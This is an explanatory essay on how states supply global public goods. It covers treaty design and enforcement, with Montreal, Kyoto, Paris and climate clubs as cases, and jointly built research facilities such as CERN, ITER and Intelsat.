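The best use of aid depends on how contributions combine. Suppose three countries contribute 7, 4 and 1, and the first transfers 3 units to the last, so that each contributes 4. A weakest-link good rises from 1 to 4 without extra spending. A summation good stays at 12, unless the poorer country can produce more with the same money. A best-shot good falls from 7 to 4. Rich countries that want a weakest-link good therefore have a selfish reason to spend money abroad. For a best-shot good, spreading a research budget evenly across countries could delay the discovery.

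Barrett thinks a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because these goods require every country to take part. Caparrós and Finus are more hopeful. In their model, even a treaty that includes every country can be stable if one country wants far more of the good than the rest and pays the others to join. If any member then left, all of them would return to the outcome they had without an agreement. Their result depends on the payments, so a treaty with targets but no payments would still be open to Barrett's objection.

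Bottom-up provision should work best when contributions add up, each requires little from its contributor, and no single missing contribution does much harm. It should also suit best-shot goods when attempts require few resources. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about 65 percent of the time, without anyone assigning the work. An open community should find weakest-link goods harder to provide, because every newcomer is another possible weak link. It would need to exclude careless contributors or repair their work.

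All of these are predictions from simple models, which the record of treaties, shared laboratories and volunteer projects can test.

### Why the rule can be hard to identify

One good may follow different rules at different stages. Discovering an antibiotic is a best-shot problem, since one successful laboratory is enough. Distributing it is closer to summation, because each patient treated adds to the benefit. Keeping it effective is a weakest-link problem, or at least a weaker-link one, because misuse in any country can breed resistance. The firm that discovered the drug couldn't make doctors in every country prescribe it carefully.

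Experts also disagree about which rule applies. Caparrós and Finus treat COVID-19 control as a weakest-link good, arguing that an outbreak anywhere puts every other country at risk. But a country that controls its own outbreak can save many lives even if its neighbours do badly, so "weaker-link" seems the better description. Climate policy is a summation problem if damage rises steadily with emissions, and a threshold problem if the main danger is a tipping point. It is not a weakest-link problem on either view because, as Anomaly notes, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation to matter.

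Costs and benefits can change the game even if everyone agrees on how contributions combine. Arce and Sandler compare two weaker-link games in which each of two players can give 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. In both games, each player has a net gain of 4 if both give 2 units. In the first game, neither player can do better by giving less, so full contribution is an equilibrium. In the second, returns diminish faster, and a player who cuts back to 1 unit has a net gain of 4.5. Full contribution is therefore not an equilibrium, and in equilibrium one player gives 1 unit while the other gives nothing. Costs also matter in practice. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change are both summation problems, but, as Anomaly points out, the chemicals that damage ozone had fairly cheap substitutes while fossil fuels did not.

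Governments can sometimes choose a target that follows an easier rule. Barrett argues that a climate treaty based on emission cuts depends heavily on enforcement, because each country can gain by cutting a little less than it promised. Countries could instead use a treaty to develop a new technology and agree on its adoption. Developing it would be an all-or-nothing project whose cost they could share. If the technology became more attractive as more countries used it, the rest would have their own reasons to adopt it once enough others had.

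## What treaties need in order to supply a public good

States that want to supply a global public good together usually write a treaty. Joining is voluntary, a member can generally withdraw after giving notice, and no court or police force can make it comply. The treaty must therefore be a self-enforcing agreement, one that members keep because leaving or cheating would make them worse off.

### Joining matters more than complying

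Governments have an excellent record of complying with the treaties they join. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, considers two explanations. Breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation and makes later agreements harder to get, which may be enough to make states comply. Or governments may sign only treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

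Barrett thinks both explanations neglect the decision to join. A government that dislikes its obligations does not need to cheat, because it can withdraw or never sign. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member, so a penalty that keeps states from leaving will also keep them from cheating. The main problem for negotiators is therefore to make membership worthwhile.

### Severe and credible punishments

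A punishment has to be both severe and credible, as Barrett defines those terms in the paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. It is severe if a country does better by cooperating than by defecting and being punished. It is credible if the other countries do better by punishing the defector than by leaving it unpunished.

The simplest punishment is to stop supplying the good. For example, two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to stop cleaning it if the other does. Suppose each cleanup costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each country. If both clean up, each gains 0.2. If one stops, the other is paying 1 for a benefit of 0.6, so it will stop too. The threat is severe because the defector ends up with nothing instead of 0.2, and credible because the punisher avoids a loss of 0.4.

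In the ten-country game, where a contribution costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to every country, the same threat is not credible. If one country leaves a treaty of ten, the other nine each still gain 1.7 if they all keep contributing, and nothing if they all stop. The table shows the same calculation for smaller treaties.

| Members | Each member's gain | If one leaves, each of the others would gain by carrying on | What the leaver gets |
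|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1, so they stop | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2, so they carry on | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.8, so they carry on | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7, so they carry on | 2.7 |

Only a treaty with four members is self-enforcing. It produces a net gain of 8 for the world, of a possible 20. With a hundred countries, it would still have four members. If each contribution were worth 0.6 instead of 0.3, the treaty would shrink to two members, because any two countries would then gain by contributing without the rest. More generally, cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it, a result that Barrett finds depressing.

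Letting countries choose how much to contribute doesn't help much. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, presents the standard model, in which each further unit costs its supplier more than the last. Members of a treaty with *m* members each supply *m* times as much as they would alone, if their costs start from zero. The advantage of staying in over leaving is then

(m − 1)(3 − m)a² ÷ 2

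where *a* is what one unit is worth to each country. This is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any larger number, so at most three countries join. Harstad notes that real treaties are often much larger than the model predicts, which has led economists to look for what it leaves out.

Large treaties often require little of their members, which may explain why so many countries join. If the obligations are light, a small penalty is enough to keep everyone in, and every member free rides by doing too little. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is supplying much of the good.

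Patience is another possible explanation. Game theorists have shown that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain full cooperation, because each fears that a betrayal would end it for good. Barrett objects that this result assumes the players cannot renegotiate. After a betrayal, the nine remaining countries would have good reason to keep cooperating, so with three or more players the threat to end cooperation may not deter betrayal.

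Negotiators who want more than four countries to contribute have to use some other reward or penalty.

### Minimum participation and trade restrictions

Many treaties take effect only when a set number of states have ratified them. In the ten-country game, a minimum of four would let a country sign early without the risk of contributing while too few others do. A minimum of ten would not make every country essential, because if one refused to sign, the other nine would do better to write a new treaty without it. That requirement therefore has the same credibility problem as the threat to stop supplying the good.

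Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose each country also gains 0.15 from free trade with each of the others, and treaty members stop trading with non-members. Joining still lowers a country's payoff in the public goods game by 0.7. If six others are members, the country can trade with those six by joining or with the three outsiders by staying out. Joining adds only 0.45 in gains from trade, so it stays out. If seven others are members, it has seven trading partners if it joins and two if it doesn't. Joining now adds 0.75, so it joins.

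Seven is therefore a tipping point. Once the treaty has seven members, the last three join and all ten trade freely. This example follows the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), which shows why the two tools should be combined. If the treaty takes effect only at the tipping point, no country starts a trade conflict that too few others support.

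Restricting trade hurts the countries that do it, so this threat can lack credibility too. It is most credible where production could move to non-members when members cut back, a problem known as "leakage". Leakage usually makes free riding worse, but it also gives members a reason of their own to shut out non-members' goods.

Trade restrictions may still be too mild to work. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention have restricted trade with countries that undermine its catch limits, with little effect. The convention had only about 35 parties when Barrett wrote for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, so an excluded fleet could sell its fish elsewhere.

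### Payments to poorer members

Some countries would lose by joining even if everyone else joined, because they care less about the good or have more urgent uses for their money. Threatening them with trade restrictions might work, but Barrett considers it unfair to punish countries that have no interest in the good as if they were free riders. Paying their costs removes that objection, so they can then face the same penalties as everyone else.

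Payments don't remove the need for enforcement, because each rich country has the same incentive to let the others pay as it had to let the others cut pollution. Barrett concludes that payments without a credible penalty barely change how much a treaty can achieve.

### Monitoring and the tanker rules

No penalty works if members can cheat unseen. Harstad derives a condition for a treaty whose members would abandon cooperation if they caught anyone cheating:

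q ≥ 1/δ − 1

Here *q* is the chance of detection, and δ is how much a government values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. A government with a δ of 0.9 will comply if the chance of detection is at least 11 percent. If δ is 0.6, perhaps because the government expects to lose the next election, the chance must be at least 67 percent. A milder punishment than the end of cooperation would require a higher chance of detection in both cases.

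Negotiators can sometimes raise that chance by regulating something easier to see. Oil tankers used to fill their empty tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, then flush the oily water into the sea. This released more oil than the tanker accidents that made the news. From the 1920s, governments negotiated limits on how much oil ships could discharge in certain zones, mostly near coasts. These limits failed because governments had no effective way to enforce them at sea.

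In the 1970s, negotiators tried another approach in the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. It required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors can check for these tanks in port, and ports can turn away ships that lack them. According to Barrett's account for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, compliance has been perfect. By November 2003, the convention had 127 parties with almost 97 percent of the world's shipping tonnage.

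The equipment standard also spread by itself once enough states had adopted it. A tanker is worth more to its owner if it can enter more ports, so each port that enforced the standard gave owners another reason to meet it. Shipyards could build the new design more cheaply as orders grew, and as more tankers complied, ports lost less business by refusing those that didn't. A later rule requiring double hulls, which reduce spills in accidents, relied on the same incentives.

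Equipment standards commit everyone to one technical solution, even if a cheaper one exists. They work best where users depend on a shared network. A country that builds a cleaner power station, by contrast, doesn't give its neighbours a reason to build one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol combines most of these tools. It protects the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. The United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in the late 1970s.

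In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the United States would gain from the protocol and what it would gain by making the same cuts alone. Barrett reproduces the estimates in the paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |
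| Benefit to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | – | 65 to 1 | 170 to 1 |

The United States had an overwhelming reason to cut its own emissions, whatever other countries did. But on these figures, US cuts alone would have saved almost none of the ozone layer by 2100. Other countries had to act too, and many stood to gain much less.

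The original protocol required members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Members could not trade with non-members in CFCs or products containing them. The protocol also allowed a ban on products made using CFCs, but members never needed to impose it.

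In the 1990 amendments, industrial countries agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. By 2006 they had paid $1.6 billion into a fund for this purpose, with no serious defaults. Developing countries would be no worse off if they joined, but would lose trade if they stayed out. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members signaled that they might restrict its trade, which Barrett says was enough.

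### Was Montreal simply easy?

A sceptic can argue that the protocol's design deserves little of the credit. CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes, as Anomaly points out, and a small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The largest economy would have cut its CFC use anyway. Barrett also counts protecting the ozone layer among the relatively easy cases.

This explains the first cuts better than it explains why members went on to phase out almost 100 chemicals. Each extension of the protocol probably cost more and brought smaller benefits than the last, so the incentive to leave should have grown. Cheap substitutes also don't explain why countries with other priorities joined. There is some direct evidence that the trade restrictions mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify because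 of the restrictions.

The objection is much stronger as a warning against copying the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's trade restrictions could be narrow because only certain products contained CFCs. The small number of producers should have made monitoring easier, and substitutes kept the payments affordable. For a good without those advantages, the same clauses might be too weak or too costly to use.

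### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good that needed almost no punishment, because even the last country with the disease would probably save more on vaccination than elimination would cost. The World Health Organization ran the campaign through votes of its assembly, without a treaty that penalised countries that fell behind.

Some poor countries wanted to eliminate smallpox but lacked the means, so the campaign needed outside money. It received about $98 million over roughly ten years. Members had to pay about a third of this under the assembly's vote, and the rest came from voluntary contributions and bilateral aid. Voluntary money arrived slowly, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett suspects that governments didn't realise how much they stood to gain. According to *New approaches to measles eradication, with special reference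 to Africa*, the United States now saves as much every 26 days as it contributed in total.

Smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Estimates for that year put the benefits of eradicating it at $1.35 billion a year, with about $1 billion going to developing countries and $350 million to industrial ones. At a 3 percent discount rate, a permanent benefit of that size is worth $45 billion. Dividing that by the cost of $98 million gives the reported benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1.

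That calculation counts only outside aid as a cost. Countries where smallpox was endemic paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, which implies a total of about $300 million and a ratio nearer 150 to 1. However, 459 to 1 may be roughly right if only additional spending counts. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, as writing that most of these countries spent little more on eradication than they were already spending on control.

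Neither ratio accounts for the considerable risk of failure. Eradication may have required a pause in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to bring about. Some countries have since paid to stockpile vaccine in case somebody releases the virus deliberately. Eradication was still an extraordinarily good investment, but investors in 1967 could not have counted on a return of 459 to 1.

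### From Kyoto to Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Barrett criticised its negotiators for working out targets and timetables before asking what they could enforce. Like the Montreal Protocol, it had a minimum participation clause, but it had no trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as other countries joined. Without the United States, the protocol needed Russia's ratification to take effect. Australia stayed out at first, and Canada joined only after some hesitation.

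The 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own pledge, which made it easy to join, and nearly every country did. But countries deciding how much to contribute still faced the incentives that cause undersupply.

When the UN Environment Programme assessed the results in October 2026, about two-thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges, according to its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If governments kept those pledges in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent lower than in 2025. Keeping the overshoot of the agreement's 1.5°C goal as small as possible would require a 45 percent reduction. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Meeting every 2030 and 2035 target would reduce that only to 2.6°C, the same as projected a year earlier.

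The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying climate convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The remaining members have no agreed penalty to impose. They met in Antalya in November 2026 and failed to agree even on guidance about what a pledge should contain, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

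Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports average growth of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent since 2016. The UN Environment Programme finds that climate policies have had real effects, and that solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused, since a government can also adopt cheap solar power out of self-interest.

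### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate agreement with a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's. Members of a "climate club" would adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's model, all countries join under some combinations of tax and tariff, so none pays the tariff.

Barrett and Dannenberg object that this model assumes every country has agreed in advance not to retaliate against the club. That promise is not credible because a country facing a tariff usually does better by imposing one in return. With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. If the gains from trade are too small compared with the savings from free riding, there is no tipping point.

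They tested the idea with students at two German universities, in groups of five. In each round, a player could either keep 5 tokens or contribute, which gave every member of the group, including the contributor, 2 tokens. Trade with each partner was worth another 3 tokens in one version and 1 in the other. At €0.04 a token, full cooperation over 25 rounds would have earned each player €22 in the first version and €14 in the second.

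For the first five rounds, the players' trade did not depend on whether they contributed. They then voted on whether to link trade to contributions, so that contributors and non-contributors would lose their trade with each other. They voted again after every five rounds. In some groups, a single vote was enough to create the link for everybody. In others, linking worked like a treaty that needed three or four votes out of five, depending on the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute.

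| Value of trade | How groups could link | Groups that ever linked | How many of these cooperated well | Contributions in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote | 19 of 20 | 15 | 94% |
| High | Treaty | 19 of 20 | Nearly all | 99% |
| Low | One vote | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half | 72% |
| Low | Treaty | 15 of 20 | All | 100% |

By comparison, groups that were not linked at the end contributed between 17 and 36 percent. Groups took longer to link under the treaty rule. When trade was worth little, only 8 of 20 groups linked at the first vote under this rule, compared with all 20 when one vote was enough. But groups that linked without enough support seldom recovered.

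The results favour negotiating a club with a minimum membership over hoping that one country's tariffs will attract followers. They don't show whether a real club could reach its tipping point, because all the players had identical interests and unlinked groups could never lose their trade, whereas a real club that failed might start a trade war. Barrett also doubted, in 1999, that customs officers could work out the emissions from producing every traded good. The European Union has since introduced a carbon charge on some imports, but unilaterally. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries complained at Antalya about its effects.

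### When a threshold does the enforcing

If countries would face a catastrophe for doing too little, that threat can replace a punishment in a treaty, because the catastrophe is severe and no country has to choose to impose it. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can then sustain the efficient outcome if the danger is great enough and countries know the threshold for triggering it.

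Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how precisely people have to know a tipping point to act together to avoid it. In their experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold. The threshold was either exactly 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150.

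An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Once the group's total is within the range, one more chip lowers the probability of losing €15 by 10 percentage points if the range is 10 chips wide, which is worth €1.50, and by 5 points if it is 20 chips wide, which is worth €0.75. The chip is therefore worth more than it costs only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

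| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a threshold between 145 and 155, the other six groups contributed enough to have at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 10 chips wider, every group suffered the loss. Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened, although the players made them in the same way each time. The experiment used students who played once for real money, so the exact dividing line doesn't apply to the climate. But the estimates of dangerous carbon dioxide levels that Barrett and Dannenberg mention run from 350 to 550 parts per million, which is proportionally far wider than any range that worked in the laboratory.

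*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

### Conditions for a successful treaty

A treaty can manage with little enforcement if each country gains by doing its part once the others have done theirs, as with smallpox. For a good that tempts countries to free ride, the chances are best when:

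- every member gains from full cooperation, after payments to those that would otherwise lose;
- richer members have an obligation to make those payments, backed by the same penalties as the rest of the treaty;
- joining becomes more attractive as others join, because outsiders lose trade, access to ports or something else they value;
- the treaty takes effect only when it has enough members to reach that tipping point;
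- staying out costs a country more than it saves by free riding, even if it can trade with other outsiders;
- members would rather impose the penalty than tolerate a defector;
- members can check compliance cheaply, if necessary by regulating equipment instead of behaviour;
- substitutes or new technology keep the cost of contributing low enough for members to tighten the treaty later without driving anyone out.

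## What jointly built research facilities need

States also supply global public goods by pooling money to build a facility that none of them would pay for alone. The best-known example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory. These projects are top-down, like the Montreal Protocol, but their members face different temptations.

### How pooled construction differs from restraint

A particle accelerator is an all-or-nothing good, usually in the middle case of Barrett's rule, where no member would pay for it alone but all of them together would gain. A country whose share is essential therefore cannot free ride, because the accelerator can't be built without it. It also can't hide a missed payment, since the laboratory has a record of who has paid. Under a treaty that limits pollution, by contrast, each member has to give something up every year, and a country that stops still benefits from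 what the others do.

Members have more reason to continue as the work proceeds. Suppose a facility will cost 100 and is worth 120 to its members together. Once they have spent 60, another 40 will get them the full 120. If the estimated total cost then rises to 170, they must spend another 110 to get 120, so finishing is still worthwhile, even though they would not have started at that price. This makes joint projects hard to abandon halfway but prone to overruns.

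Members can also keep non-payers away from the equipment, even if they publish everything they find. In the ten-country game, a contributor lost 0.7 because it got back only 0.3 of each unit it paid in. Suppose the money builds a laboratory whose published findings are worth the same 0.3 to every country, and members also get research time and training worth 0.8. If the laboratory goes ahead, each member gains 0.1 by contributing. The findings are a public good, and access to the equipment is a club good that gives countries a reason to pay.

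CERN has used its power to exclude participants. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, as Chatham House notes, and ended CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024. Physicists at Russian institutes largely lost access to the experiments, but they can still read the results.

### CERN

After the Second World War, many of Europe's physicists were leaving for better-equipped laboratories in the United States. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski) documents how the founders proceeded in small steps. In 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. The general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, passed a supporting resolution in 1950. In February 1952, governments set up a temporary council to plan the laboratory,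 a step that committed them to very little. Twelve states signed the full convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954 (CERN, 2014).

The American physicist Isidor Rabi had put the resolution to UNESCO. In an essay on CERN's origins, Seifert argues that the US government supported the plan because it would tie West Germany to its neighbours and a laboratory without reactors might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert describes the account as partly inference, so it is weak evidence about American motives.

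The rules are in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971. Several of them deal with problems that also trouble treaties:

- **Starting.** The convention took effect once seven states had ratified it, if they included Switzerland, the host, and covered at least 75 percent of the budget. Britain and France were each due to pay 23.84 percent. The project could therefore have started without one of them, but only if nearly every other signatory had joined.
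- **Paying.** Members contribute in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. The council can cap the largest shares and reduce those of poorer members.
- **Joining late.** A newcomer must contribute to what the others have already spent on construction, and this money reduces their payments. A country therefore gains little by waiting for others to build the laboratory.
- **Voting.** Each state has one vote, whatever it pays. Budgets need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and new members need unanimous approval. A state that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.
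- **Leaving.** No member could give notice during the first seven years. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice.

The convention also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Governments could accept this easily because they did not expect high-energy physics to produce weapons or products. They did not have to fear that a partner would use the findings to undercut their industries, or that small countries would vote to disclose a large country's secrets. The convention still lets members withhold information for security reasons.

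Agreement was harder when members wanted different things. In the 1960s, CERN planned a much larger accelerator, and several countries competed to host it. In 1968, Britain declined to take part. The dispute ended in 1971, after CERN redesigned the machine to fit beside its existing site near Geneva and Britain rejoined the plan. CERN's amended convention lets members choose which programmes to join and pay only for those, but each member must support at least one of the basic programmes.

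### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want to show that a reactor can produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into its fuel. This knowledge could support a large industry, unlike CERN's findings.

The members of ITER, the international fusion reactor project, first had to choose a site. France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and the dispute delayed the project until 2005. France was chosen after Europe agreed to pay almost half of the construction cost and to fund other fusion research with Japan.

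Each member also wanted its own companies to learn to build a fusion plant. According to ITER's *FAQs*, members therefore make about 90 percent of their contributions in kind, as finished components and buildings. Europe is responsible for about 45.5 percent of construction, and the other six members for about 9.1 percent each. The members divided the work into roughly 140 procurement arrangements, each with a fixed value in a special accounting unit. A member is credited with that value when it delivers the part, whatever the part cost to make, so it has a reason to control its spending.

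Contributing in kind makes the project harder to manage. Cash contributions add up, but a reactor needs every essential part, so in-kind delivery changes a summation problem into something close to a weakest-link one. If 140 deliveries each had an independent 99 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all of them doing so would be only about 24 percent. The parts must also fit together. ITER acknowledges that growing from four members to seven raised costs by creating many more points where one member's work meets another's. By contrast, the laboratories in the Human Genome Project could divide up the sequencing because one laboratory's delay did not stop the others.

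In 2022, ITER reported defects in the reactor's vacuum vessel and thermal shield that required extensive repairs. These defects and the pandemic made the 2016 schedule impossible to meet. Under the 2024 plan, research starts with a more complete machine, which makes up some of the lost time.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 or 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
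| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

Assembly has recently gone better. In July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules almost six months early. They installed the seventh in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

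Nobody publishes an official total cost for ITER, because each member pays for its parts in its own currency and at its own prices. The original construction estimate, based on the 2001 design, was €5 billion. The latest official European estimate comes from Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's share. Its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) gives expected spending of €27.6 billion in 2025 prices, including €23.3 billion to build ITER. The rest is mostly for operation and related research. If €23.3 billion were exactly 45.5 percent of the total, construction would cost about €51 billion at European prices. That is probably too high, since Europe also bears administrative and transport costs that the other members do not.

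Members have not settled how to pay for the new plan. The European Court of Auditors found that the ITER Council had endorsed it only as a working plan, without formally approving it or its costs, although ITER describes it as approved. In its accounts for 2025, Fusion for Energy still treats the cost proposal as unapproved. The ITER Agreement expires in 2042. The council can extend it by ten years, but it would still end seven years before the project does, so members will need a further agreement.

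A binding share does not guarantee prompt payment. France cut its 2024 contribution from €126.6 million to €60 million and is paying the rest later. The European Union cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2023 to 2025 by about €1.05 billion. But the agency had paid €12 billion towards ITER's construction by the end of 2025, and abandoning the project would leave Europe with an unfinished reactor.

### Intelsat

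Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964, built and ran a satellite network for international telephone calls and television. Unlike CERN or ITER, it was a commercial service, but here too countries had to work out how to own something together. The network was a club good, since many countries could use it but none could connect without permission and payment. Because its capacity was limited, it would have become a rival good once the channels filled up.

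The United States had the rockets and most of the satellite technology. Under the interim agreement, Comsat, the private company representing the United States, began with 61 percent of the ownership and votes and also managed the system. New members would reduce its share, but not below 50.6 percent. For major decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat could therefore block any major decision but needed some support from other members to pass one.

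Other members accepted this because they wanted the service soon. They also pressed for a more equal arrangement, which took effect in 1973 and tied each member's ownership to its use of the network. A country that made more of the calls supplied more of the capital, received more of the return and had more votes on the board, up to a limit of 40 percent. Comsat's share fell to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s as other countries' traffic grew.

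This gave a leading state far more influence than CERN's rules would have. The United States also had power outside the organisation, and agreed to launch the French and German Symphonie satellites in the 1970s only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The episode strengthened Europe's case for building its own rocket.

Intelsat stopped being an intergovernmental operator because its members no longer needed to pool their money. From the late 1980s, private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables offered the same service. Competitors objected to Intelsat's legal privileges, and in 2000 the US Congress passed a law restricting its access to the American market unless it privatised. In July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, whose shares went to the organisation's investors. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept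 serving poorer and remote countries.

### The three compared

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision rule** | One vote per state, with two-thirds majorities for budgets | Unanimity for the most important decisions | Votes weighted by ownership, which followed use from 1973 |
| **Secrecy** | Publishes results and does no military work | Members share results and intellectual property | Members shared a service, but US firms led in the technology |
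| **Speed** | First accelerator three years after the convention took effect | First operation about 27 years after the agreement took effect | First satellite within a year of the interim agreement |
| **Leader's incentive to join** | None of the members was far ahead, and the United States supported the plan from outside | Sharing the cost of a reactor that no member would fund alone | A global market, with control over major decisions |

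Intelsat was fast partly because Comsat had begun work on the first satellite before the agreement. ITER is a much harder engineering problem than CERN's first accelerator was. Voting rules alone therefore can't explain the differences in speed, though having a single manager with cash to spend probably helped both CERN and Intelsat.

ITER maintains that no member has the money and skills to build the reactor alone. For the largest members, unwillingness seems a better explanation than lack of money. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and later returned. The United Kingdom, which had taken part through the European Union, announced in 2023 that it would pursue its own fusion strategy. At least 43 private fusion ventures now operate, with more than $7 billion of investment. The auditors warn that competing projects could make ITER less relevant before it delivers results.

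Joint ownership can also keep countries working together after they cut other ties. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still has a role in ITER despite European sanctions. Excluding Russia would have meant replacing the parts it makes. CERN could end its agreement with Russia more easily because it receives most of its money in cash from its members.

### Is CERN a selected success?

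People who propose joint laboratories tend to cite CERN. Hoos and Irgens, who want a "CERN for AI", attribute CERN's success to six features, including a treaty, stable public funding and a single site. But a list drawn from one success can't show which features mattered. ITER also has a treaty, public funding and a single site, and it is many years late. Other joint projects did worse than ITER.

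In the 1960s, European governments tried to build a satellite launcher, Europa, together. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, with no strong central manager. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments cancelled it in 1973. Its successor, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and was very successful. France paid for most of Ariane's development, and the French space agency managed the work. This change in management probably contributed to Ariane's success, though engineers had also learned from the earlier failures.

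The United States chose a site in Texas for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and designed it before securing foreign partners. Few countries wanted to pay for a machine that another government had already planned and would control. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after spending some $2 billion.

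Physicists from many countries completed a technical design for the International Linear Collider in 2013, and Japan was the leading candidate to host it. Japan wanted other governments to promise money, but they were waiting for Japan to offer a site. The Japanese government declined to commit in 2019, and in 2022 its expert panel advised setting aside the question of a host.

The objection is therefore right that CERN is a poor guide to the odds that a proposed joint laboratory will succeed. Nobody has a complete list of the joint laboratories that scientists have proposed, so we can't calculate a success rate. But CERN isn't a lone exception. Chatham House points out that it inspired organisations in molecular biology and astronomy, some of which have also lasted for decades.

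### Conditions for pooled construction

Members must want the facility but be unwilling to build it alone, and no better substitute should be likely to appear before it is finished. They also need benefits of their own in return for paying, such as research time and training, because the published findings will be available to everyone. Contracts for domestic industry can be another such benefit, but dividing the construction among members means that a failure by any one supplier could hold up the project. If members insist on contributing parts, one manager needs the authority to set the design and settle disputes about how the parts fit together.

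Before construction begins, members should agree on the site, each member's share of the cost and a limit on early withdrawal. Requiring a minimum level of funding before the project starts keeps the first signatories from paying for one that never does, and charging latecomers removes the incentive to wait. The agreement also needs rules for cost overruns, since members will find it hard to stop once they have spent billions.

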